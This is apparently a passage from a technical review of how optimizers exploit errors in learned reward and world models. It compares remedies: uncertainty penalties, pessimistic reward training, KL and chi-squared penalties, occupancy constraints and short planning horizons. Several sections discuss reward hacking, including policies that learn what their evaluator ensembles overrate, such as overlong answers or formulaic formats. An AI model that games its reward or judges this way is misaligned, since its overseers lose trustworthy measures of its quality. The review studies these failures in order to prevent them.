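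Choosing the strength of the penalty is difficult in both settings. Coste and colleagues report λ = 0.5 for best-of-n because it worked best in their experiments, though many other values also worked well. In offline reinforcement learning, it is fairly common to tune such hyperparameters by running policies in the real environment, which a user with only recorded data can't do.

### Training the estimate to be low

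Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, found that uncertainty estimates could be inaccurate, particularly when an agent had to generalize to behaviour absent from the data. COMBO does without them. It trains a value function Q(s, a), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy, by minimizing

β × (average Q on simulated steps − average Q on recorded steps) + the usual prediction error.

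The current policy generates the simulated steps inside the dynamics model, so training lowers the value of whatever the policy does there and raises the value of recorded behaviour. Where the policy's behaviour matches the recorded behaviour, the two effects cancel, so only unfamiliar behaviour loses value. COMBO scored highest on 9 of the 12 datasets in a comparison with earlier methods. Its settings were chosen without running any policy in the real environment.

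Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do something similar for reward models. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model r and continues training it to minimize

(average r of best-of-n winners − average r of reference answers) + β × prediction loss on the human comparisons.

The winners are the answers that r ranks highest, so each round of training lowers the scores of answers that r may be overrating. The prediction loss stops training from lowering scores that the human comparisons support. With β = 10, for example, PET will reduce the winners' lead by 3 points only if the prediction loss rises by less than 0.3.

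On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, summaries chosen by best-of-n selection beat human-written ones 32.0% of the time with the original reward model and 39.2% with PET. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point but generally matched or beat several established methods, including one that gets its pessimism from a chi-squared penalty on distance from the reference policy. In theory, best-of-n selection with PET does about as well as with any other reward model, provided the data cover the answers that the other model would select, which is again single-policy coverage.

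The two objectives have nearly the same form, but a larger β makes COMBO more pessimistic and PET less so. Both lower the estimate for what the optimizer currently selects and use data to limit how far it falls. This makes them good at removing errors the data don't support, but less useful against errors in the data. If human raters consistently prefer long answers to better short ones, PET's prediction loss will penalize lowering the scores of long answers.

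### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose an ensemble assigns three candidates the predicted values and uncertainties below, and the optimizer maximizes the predicted value minus λ times the uncertainty, with λ = 2. The candidates can be plans rated by several world models or answers rated by several reward models.

| Candidate | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Penalized score | True value |
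|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 8 |
| C | 13 | 0.3 | 12.4 | 4 |

Without a penalty, the optimizer picks B. B might be a plan that crosses ground the training data barely cover, or an answer in a style that few raters compared. The models' estimates for B differ, so the penalty correctly moves it below A.

The penalty then selects C, which is worse than B. All the models overrate C by about 9 points, so they agree and the uncertainty is small. C might be a plan that relies on a fault in the recordings used to train every world model, or an answer whose length and neat formatting every reward model scores too highly. A larger λ doesn't help, because C has the lowest uncertainty of the three and its lead over A only grows. This is consistent with the theory, which requires an allowance of at least 9 for C, while the ensemble supplied 0.6.

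Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in real reward models. For each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five pretraining runs. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on the summarization comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices.

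Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs protected better against reward hacking than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused a formulaic answer format. All the models in an ensemble made similar errors about these outputs, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

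This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues, whose pessimistic rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n, even though the members of their ensembles differed only in fine-tuning. The labels may explain some of the difference. Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold model and flipped some at random, and separately trained models are likely to absorb random flips differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, in which people can all err in the same direction.

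Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can hide. Suppose J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The error of their mean score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

while their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J,

provided no judge is systematically harsher than the others on the prompt. For five judges with σ² = 1, this gives:

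| Correlation of the judges' errors | Variance of the mean score's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

As the judges' errors become more alike, the ensemble becomes less accurate but appears more certain. Adding judges helps little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the variance of their average error only from 0.60 to 0.50.

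Search then amplifies the remaining error. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. This bound leaves aside any offset common to all answers. For one judge and 100 answers, the bound is 3.0. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 lower it to 2.4, but increasing the search to 10,000 answers raises it to 3.3. The bound also covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors continue to meet the same condition while the search adapts. A policy that learns what its judges overrate could easily violate that condition.

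Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If five judges all give an answer 13, they might be right, or the answer might be worth 4 and all five might overrate it by 9. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires an outside measurement of quality or an additional assumption. The argument doesn't rely on anything specific to language models, so it should apply equally to world models that predict the return of a plan.

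For learned dynamics models, Tian and colleagues took problems that the planner had solved at some iteration and tested whether any score could separate later plans that still worked from later plans that failed. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

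| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of the other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Tian and colleagues explain that the planner has already optimized the predicted trajectory to look as if it reaches the goal, so a score based only on this trajectory reveals little wrong. Scores based on the planned actions did no better overall, reaching at most 0.63 on Wall and 0.56 on Cube. All of these scores were computed for plans from a single world model, so the results don't directly test disagreement among separately trained models. On Wall, however, the fault was in the recorded positions, and an ensemble trained on the same recordings would probably have learned the same fault.

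Jin and colleagues' theory assumes that every recorded reward and next state comes from the environment the agent will face. The faulty Wall recordings broke the equivalent assumption, and preference data break it whenever raters consistently prefer the worse answer. More data of the same kind makes the problem worse for a pessimistic optimizer, because the models' estimated uncertainty shrinks while the error stays.

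Shared errors are probably a more persistent problem for reward models than for world models. Executing a plan provides the outside measurement that Afrin and Shihab require, but the person who judges an answer may share the preferences of the people who labelled the training data.

### Good options that pessimism never tries

Pessimism also has a drawback when its uncertainty estimates are right. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two slot machines. The training data cover only machine 0, which pays out half the time. The predictions of an ensemble trained on these data vary much more for machine 1, so its estimated uncertainty is about ten times that of machine 0. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays machine 0 forever, no matter how good machine 1 is.

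Ni and colleagues compare the pessimistic agent with a Bayesian agent, which treats each model in the ensemble as a possible version of the world and maximizes its average return across them. The Bayesian agent remembers what has happened so far, so it learns to try machine 1 briefly and stay with it only if the rewards are good. It did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when machine 1 was worse than machine 0, and clearly better when machine 1 was better.

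Suppose the agent has 100 plays, spends ten of them on machine 1 and then correctly identifies the better machine. If machine 1 pays out 20% of the time, the agent wins an average of 47 times instead of 50. If machine 1 pays out 80% of the time, the agent wins an average of 80 times. Ni and colleagues built a full algorithm on this principle. The algorithm, which also relies on long simulated runs, performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, because the best options are most likely to be missing from that data.

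The objection is weaker against a moderate penalty. MOPO's four-legged robot did better than anything in its recordings, and in the three-candidate example, A's penalized score exceeds B's only when λ is above 1.6. If B's true value had been 14, as predicted, choosing between the two with a λ of 2 would have meant picking A and losing 4 points.

The Bayesian agent's advantage also depends on bad trials doing limited harm and on the agent recognizing them as bad. If each play of machine 1 had a 1% chance of causing damage worth 1,000 wins, ten trial plays would do 100 wins' worth of damage on average, more than the agent could gain from them. The agent would have to know about that risk to take it into account, but its estimates are least reliable for the machine it has never played. A chatbot that tries an unfamiliar answer often fails the second condition, because it may never find out whether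 the answer was good.

Where mistakes are costly, a designer can apply pessimism to the costs and leave the agent free to seek reward. The designer then adds the penalty instead of subtracting it. Ma and colleagues require a policy to satisfy

expected total of (c + κu) ≤ C,

where c is the predicted cost of a step, u the model's uncertainty, C the budget and κ the strength of the penalty. For worlds with finitely many states and actions, they give a formula for the penalty that keeps every policy during training within the budget with high probability. In their gridworlds, the method had no violations during training.

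The formula is very cautious. With 64 states, four actions and 95% confidence, it allows for a prediction error of 0.89 after 100 visits to a state and action, on a scale where 1 is a completely wrong prediction. Reducing this to 0.09 takes 10,000 visits. Ma and colleagues note that so large a penalty may leave no policy that satisfies the budget. They therefore use a smaller one and adjust it after each real run:

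κ ← κ + α × (measured cost − C)

With α = 0.01, a run that costs 35 against a budget of 25 raises κ by 0.1, and a run that costs 15 lowers it by the same amount. The agent becomes less cautious as its model improves, which partly answers Ni and colleagues' objection. But the rule raises κ only after a real run has exceeded the budget, so it suits settings where violations are undesirable but not catastrophic.

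*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) avoids that by giving the agent a policy known to be safe, though perhaps not very good. Before each action, its method, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the safe policy to the end. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds λσ to each step's cost c, where σ is the model's uncertainty. If the total is below the budget, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy takes over.

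Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has used 12. If the pessimistic estimate for its next action is 9, the total is 21 and it goes ahead. Later it has used 15 and the estimate is 11, including an uncertainty penalty of 4. The total of 26 exceeds the budget, so the agent hands over to the safe policy. The previous check had shown that the safe policy could finish within the budget from this point.

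Inside the world model, where mistakes do no harm, the agent explores optimistically and seeks out situations where the model is uncertain. Each simulated run ends when the safe policy would take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would earn. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely earn more on its own.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the safe policy really is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are wide enough to contain the true dynamics. If σ is small where the model is wrong, the check can let through an action it should have stopped.

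## Does staying close to known behaviour work in both settings?

An uncertainty penalty works only if the designer can estimate where the learned model is wrong. A designer who can't do that may still know which policy produced the model's training data. The model should be fairly accurate on whatever that policy usually does, so the designer can penalize the optimizer for departing from that behaviour. This requires a way to measure distance from the old behaviour, and the usual measure for language models has a serious weakness.

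### What the KL penalty does

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually maximize

(average of r̂(y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r̂(y) is the proxy reward of an answer y, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, the quantity r̂(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would raise the total. Solving for π gives

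π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β).

The solution is the reference policy with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(score/β). If one answer scores 2 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7.4 when β = 1 and about 55 when β = 0.5.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without this penalty. When they added it at various strengths, policies reached higher proxy scores at a given divergence but no measurably higher gold scores. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so they liken the penalty to early stopping, though they warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Early stopping helps if it comes near the peak of the gold score, but a developer in ordinary training can't observe that score and so has no direct way to find the β that stops there.

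Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, an algorithm that also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, though they could not say why.

### A rare output costs little KL

Suppose the reference policy produces an output with probability e^−20, about 2 in a billion, and a new policy produces it 5% of the time but otherwise behaves like the reference. The output has become 24 million times more likely, but KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is only 17. Multiplying 17 by the new probability of 5% gives 0.85, and the loss of probability everywhere else subtracts 0.05. The total is 0.8 nats, about the same as the divergence from picking the best of five answers.

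Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out how much proxy reward a policy can gain this way. It depends on the tail of the score distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct). Suppose a policy produces answers that score above t with frequency 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Those answers add at least about 10 to its average score, whatever t is. The KL cost depends on how rare such answers were before:

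| Chance that a reference answer scores above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.00015 |
| e^−t (light tail) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With a light tail, the policy needs a KL divergence of about 10 nats to gain its 10 points. With a heavy tail, it can achieve the same gain with an arbitrarily small KL divergence by favouring rarer answers with more extreme scores. At t = 1,000,000 it changes only one answer in 100,000, so if errors in the reward model caused those extreme scores, the average true value hardly moves. Kwa and colleagues call it catastrophic Goodhart when proxy reward grows without limit while KL divergence stays near zero and true value does not improve.

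Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value of the best KL-regularized policy grows without limit as β shrinks. They concede that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. The result doesn't apply if errors grow as answers become less familiar, as in the extremal cases described earlier.

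To see which case is realistic, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On random strings of tokens and on 16,000 texts from a chat model, the scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous test of the larger model. They also searched for high-scoring strings with a method for building adversarial inputs. The best string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03.

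So the measured reward models show little sign of catastrophic Goodhart, although light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A bounded reward rules out the unlimited version of the failure but still allows serious finite ones. For example, an error of 200 points on the e^−20 output would add 10 to the average score at a KL divergence of 0.8 nats.

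Kwa and colleagues are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. Improving ordinary answers and producing rare extreme ones then both use up the same limited divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, making the rare answers more extreme eventually raises the learned reward more than improving the ordinary ones. They think the true value would probably end up near the reference policy's, but they argue this from a toy model and don't prove it.

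### Charging for the ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence leaves out the logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the new policy's answers) − 1.

In the example, 5% of 24 million is 1.2 million, so a change that cost 0.8 nats of KL now has an enormous price. (Some papers halve the definition, which makes it 0.6 million.)

The larger number is also the more relevant one. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, which is where a developer can test it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most

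ε × √(1 + χ²).

With ε = 0.1, the limit in the example is 110, and the error can be that large. The reward model could overrate the rare output by 2,200 points and still have an error of 0.1 on reference answers, because the output almost never appears among them. Overrating 5% of outputs by 2,200 points gives an average error of 110. If the developer had kept χ² below 3, the average error could not have exceeded 0.2.

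*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) builds this into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO relies on the KL solution above, which ties an answer's reward to ln z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). The paper's method, χPO, replaces ln z with z + ln z, and the extra z acts as a chi-squared penalty. If rewards span a range R, the KL solution can multiply an answer's probability by up to about e^(R/β), while χPO can multiply it by at most about 1 + R/β. For R/β = 20, those factors are 485 million and 21.

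In one of their examples, the reference policy gives answer A half the time, and A is worth 0.5. Answers B and C each appear once in 20,000 answers, and the human comparisons happen to include neither. B is worth 1, while C and all the remaining answers are worth 0. The learned reward swaps the values of B and C, which the data can't rule out. With β = 0.05, the KL-regularized policy gives C 69% of the time, and the policy's true value is 0.16, lower than the reference policy's 0.25. With the same β, χPO gives C about 0.05% of the time and A 99.9%.

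The KL policy would have worked here if β were doubled, because C's share would have fallen to 1.5%. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore also construct a harder case in which DPO fails for every β.

With n preference comparisons, χPO is guaranteed to fall short of any other policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is 1 + χ² for the other policy, so the bound again depends on single-policy coverage. The proof assumes that the comparisons use answers from the reference policy, that the network can represent the ideal regularized policy, and that people choose between two answers with probabilities that depend only on the difference in true reward (the Bradley–Terry model). Raters who consistently prefer the worse answer violate the last assumption, so χPO does not protect against the shared errors that made reward-model ensembles fail. The constant in the bound grows exponentially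 with the range of true rewards, and the best β depends on C, which is not known in advance.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, repair DPO differently. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference policy gives the first two 45% of the time each and the third, the worst, 10%. In the only human comparison, the first answer was preferred to the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy never gives the second answer, however it divides the probability between the other two, so the trained policy may give the worst answer half the time. Liu and colleagues add a loss for failing to imitate the preferred answers, which moves all the probability to the first. They also prove a guarantee under partial coverage. Huang, Zhan and colleagues object that guarantees for this combined objective need a convexity condition that large language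 models don't meet, and show that the objective can fail without it.

### The same penalty without training

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty while choosing among sampled answers. Their method, inference-time pessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) equals 1.
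3. Go through a second set of sampled answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), and return the first one accepted.

Suppose 999 of 1,000 answers score 0 and one scores 10, with β = 1. Best-of-n always returns the outlier. Reweighting by exp(score/β), as the KL solution does, returns it 96% of the time, while the chi-squared rule returns it about 1% of the time. This protects against the outlier if its score is a reward-model error. But wide search is most useful when the outlier really is much better than the other answers, and the chi-squared rule then rejects it about 99% of the time.

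The guarantee again uses ε, the reward model's error on the reference policy's answers to the prompt. For best-of-n, the bound on the loss contains a term that grows like ε√N, and Huang, Block and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow that fast. With their rule and the ideal β, which depends on C and ε, the loss against a policy with coverage coefficient C is at most about ε√C, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For any fixed β, the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. The proof assumes bounded rewards but makes no assumption about where the reward model's errors come from. If raters misjudge common answers, though, ε is large and the guarantee is weak.

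The experiments are less decisive than the theory. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest of four reward models, picking the best of 8,192 answers lowered one language model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%, roughly the margin of error. Across three sets of tasks and four reward models, the pessimistic rule did better in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for the pessimistic rule but a fixed N for best-of-n. Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the tasks suit best-of-n because their answers are either right or wrong.

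### Similar actions, different states

Comparing whole answers is enough to check that a chatbot stays close to known behaviour when it writes a single answer, because it has no environment to change. But an agent that acts in an environment can reach unfamiliar situations by changing very few of its actions.

The robot in the earlier example gets stuck if it drives at a shut door. If the reference policy drives at the door in 1% of its steps in the hall and a new policy does so in 10%, the share of discounted time spent stuck rises from 8% to 47% with γ = 0.9. Yet the KL divergence between the two policies' actions averages only 0.08 nats per step, because the policies act the same once the robot is stuck. The chi-squared divergence between the distributions of states the two policies visit is about 2.

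*Correlated Proxies* therefore penalizes changes in the occupancy measure, which is the earlier visit counts rescaled to add up to 1. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Measure each reward's gain over the reference policy in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r,

where χ² compares the occupancy measures. The square root is the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to the true reward can contribute. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, that part contributes at most 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. A designer who knew r could set the penalty accordingly, but measuring r requires the true reward on at least some of the reference policy's behaviour.

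In one of the paper's tests, a few automated cars regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but the correlation breaks down when a policy optimizes speed alone. The other tests involve pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model with a learned reward. The researchers estimate the divergence by training a network to distinguish the two policies' states. Penalizing divergence in occupancy improved the true reward in every environment, while a penalty on divergence in actions was hard to tune in some of them. Chi-squared penalties were less sensitive to their strength than KL penalties and often led to a higher true reward.

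Measuring KL divergence over states instead of actions doesn't remove the weakness caused by its logarithm. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures.

### Policies trained inside a learned world

The natural reference for a dynamics model is the policy that controlled the robot while it recorded the training data. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta et al., 2020) uses this reference in BREMEN, a method that aims to change the policy on the real robot as few times as possible. After each deployment, BREMEN trains several dynamics models on all the data so far, and trains a network to imitate the policy that collected the latest batch. It then improves this imitation on simulated runs, limiting the KL divergence between successive policies.

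To motivate this, they cite a bound on the true return:

true return ≥ return in the model − [2γr_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ)].

In this bound, r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_m is the model's error on the data-collecting policy's states, and ε_π is the largest difference between the two policies' actions in any state. The bound weights distance from the old policy at least twice as heavily as model error, but it is nearly useless as a guarantee over long horizons. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and both errors at 0.01, the bracketed term is 598, while the highest possible return is 100.

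BREMEN did better than its bound. On four simulated robots, it learned successful policies from scratch with 5 to 10 deployments, while the comparison methods often made little progress with the same number. In a separate test on fixed datasets, it could learn from 10 to 20 times less data than is standard.

Matsushima and colleagues also report that this scheme beat an explicit KL penalty, as PPO's internal limit seemed to do for Gao and colleagues. Neither limit caps the total distance from the starting policy, since many small steps can add up to a large one. In BREMEN, the number of updates controls that distance, so the method too resembles early stopping. Perhaps small steps from a good starting policy avoid distant exploits that an optimizer with a fixed penalty would eventually reach, but neither paper tests that explanation.

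### Keeping a planner near its data

A planner produces a sequence of actions and may have no policy whose probabilities it could compare. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compare the plan with the recorded trajectories instead. They cut the recordings into short windows of consecutive states and actions, add random noise, and train a network, the denoising autoencoder, to restore the originals. The network learns to move an unusual window towards more typical ones. The planner then maximizes

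predicted return − α × (sum of ‖g(x) − x‖² over the plan's windows x),

where g(x) is the restored window. A familiar window needs little correction and costs little. Unlike a KL penalty on actions, this also charges for unfamiliar states.

The first test of a penalty for straying from known behaviour used a simulated chemical reactor, where the planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. The dynamics model had learned from about half a million steps of ordinary operation. Without the penalty, the planner changed the valve settings abruptly, and the reactor's pressure exceeded its limit even though the model had predicted a good outcome. With the penalty, the model's predictions stayed close to the reactor's actual behaviour, and production reached the target in about ten hours, much faster than under the reactor's hand-designed controllers.

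On Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the planners used ensembles of dynamics models. The penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967, though returns varied by about 3,000. Gradient-based planning failed completely without the penalty and scored 12,796 with it. On the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the planner wasn't exploiting the model, and the penalty made no noticeable difference.

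The penalty also discourages a robot from collecting new kinds of data. When Boney and colleagues used it during learning, the runner found a good gait within a few episodes but stopped improving after about ten. It never matched what an unpenalized planner achieved after 300 episodes.

A cruder way to stay close to known behaviour is to clip every action to the range in the training data. Tian and colleagues tried this with the cross-entropy method and compared it with stopping each search at an iteration chosen on separate problems. The table gives the success rate of the final plan without replanning.

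| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Clipped actions | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Early stopping | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |

Clipping helped on Wall, where the failing plans used actions that were too large. On TwoRoom, it cut the share of problems solved at some iteration but then lost by the final plan from 7% to 1%, yet overall success still fell. Together, the loss and success rates imply that the number of problems solved at some iteration dropped from 165 to about 141 of 200, so clipping had removed many good plans and few bad ones. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions were outside the clipping range, so clipping changed little, and the final plan still lost 16% of the solved problems.

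### Familiar actions in an unfamiliar order

The failing plans on Cube combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. This can happen, for example, with a robot that collects data by stepping left or right at random, one unit at a time. In 25 steps, it nearly always ends within 10 units of where it started. A plan of 25 steps to the left uses only familiar actions but ends 25 units away, where the model has no data.

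A KL penalty on actions can't single out this plan, because any fixed sequence of 25 steps has the same probability under the random policy, 1 in 34 million, and so gets the same penalty of 17 nats. A plan that alternates left and right and stays in well-covered territory gets the same penalty as the one that leaves it. Comparing the states that the plans visit does distinguish them.

A planner, however, only predicts the states it will visit, and the predicted states of a failing plan can look familiar, as the novelty scores on Wall and Cube showed. The penalty of Boney and colleagues evaluates predicted states and planned actions together, so it might detect an action that doesn't fit the predicted movement, but Tian and colleagues didn't test it on these plans.

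Their own remedy, the round-trip check, makes that comparison directly. A small network learns from the recordings which total action connects one state to the next. The planner applies this network to each pair of consecutive predicted states and penalizes any difference between the network's output and the actions it had planned. The check requires no reference policy, and the plan as a whole may be new, provided each predicted step fits the action meant to cause it. An ensemble penalty, which they tried only on Wall, reached 61%, compared with 76% for the check.

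The check can also lower success when the planner loses few solved problems. On PushT with JEPA-WM, the final plan lost only 6% of the solved problems, and adding the check reduced success from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues advise first measuring how many solved problems a planner loses, and not adding the check if it loses few.

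## Do short planning horizons work in both settings?

Another way to limit the damage from a faulty dynamics model is to use it only for short predictions, because its errors can compound over a simulated run, or rollout. Suppose a rollout has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, never recovers, and gains a false reward of 1 for every step it spends off course. A 10-step rollout then contains about 0.5 of false reward on average, and a 100-step rollout contains about 37, roughly 70 times as much.

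### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separated the length of the rollouts from the length of the task. Their method, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the agent stores what happens.
2. An ensemble of dynamics models trains on the stored steps.
3. The agent picks stored states at random and runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each.
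4. The policy trains on the simulated steps.

A rollout can start from step 700 of a real episode, so the policy can practise the late part of a task without the model having to predict 700 steps ahead.

To choose k, Janner and colleagues derive a bound that simplifies to

true return ≥ return in the branched rollouts − 2r_max × [γ^k·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m/(1 − γ)].

Here r_max is the largest reward per step, ε_π is how much the policy has changed since it collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on the new policy's behaviour. Longer rollouts contain more of the new policy's behaviour, which shrinks the first term, but they rely more on the model, which increases the second. Going from k steps to k + 1 improves the bound only if γ^k·ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best length under the bound is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05 and 11 steps for an error of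 0.09. If the error is 0.10 or more, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all.

A developer usually knows the model's error only on the old policy's data. To allow for the change of policy, the worst-case bound adds 2ε_π to that error. The total is always larger than ε_π, so the bound is always tightest at a rollout length of k = 0. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how fast the error actually grows as the policy changes. It grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which justifies using short rollouts rather than none.

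On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, MBPO worked best when the rollouts lengthened from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts still gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and with 500 steps the policy could not learn effectively. On a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm did without a model after 3 million.

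Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation and found little. The Hopper policy's returns in the model closely tracked its real returns, and across their environments the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate them. They attribute the low level of exploitation to the short rollouts. But MBPO also picks a random member of its ensemble for every simulated step, which probably makes exploits unreliable, much as the added noise did in Doom, so the short horizon may be only part of the reason.

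Planners that search at decision time can also look too far ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of already trained world models on four tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, the return on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the default of 6. The planner observes the real state after every step and plans again, so it never needs an accurate prediction 20 steps ahead.

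The comparison of three models in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* showed that better one-step accuracy doesn't reliably improve long-range planning. One suggested explanation is that a more accurate model leads the search to commit to near-maximal actions, which the planner's objective doesn't penalize until the end of the plan. The models also differed in how much history they used, so accuracy may not be the cause.

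### How short is short enough?

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats a short horizon as protection against overfitting. The planner's discount factor can differ from the one the designer uses to judge performance. If the planner's discount factor is 0, only the immediate reward counts, so errors in the dynamics can't affect its choice. As the factor rises, more policies become optimal under some possible dynamics, which gives the planner more ways to fit the noise in its data. Under mild conditions, the number of such policies in a world with 10 states and 2 actions rises from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible.

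Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, judging performance with a discount factor of 0.99. The planner learned its model from 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten steps each. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. Planning further ahead probably helps little in worlds this random, so the exact number matters less than the trend. A designer can choose the discount factor by cross-validation, which means planning in a model fitted to part of the data and evaluating the plan in a model fitted to the rest. In these tests, cross-validation came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size.

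Jiang and colleagues' theory also covers rewards estimated from the same data, so a shorter horizon can help a multi-step agent whose reward model has seen too few examples. But it can't help as much as it does with dynamics errors. With a discount factor of 0, dynamics errors have no effect, but errors in the learned reward still do, because the planner picks the action with the highest learned reward.

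*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an exact limit for dynamics errors. It calls a learned model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the true dynamics favour one by more than ε and the learned dynamics favour the other by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

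The tolerance ε is the largest inversion the designer will accept. The model error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

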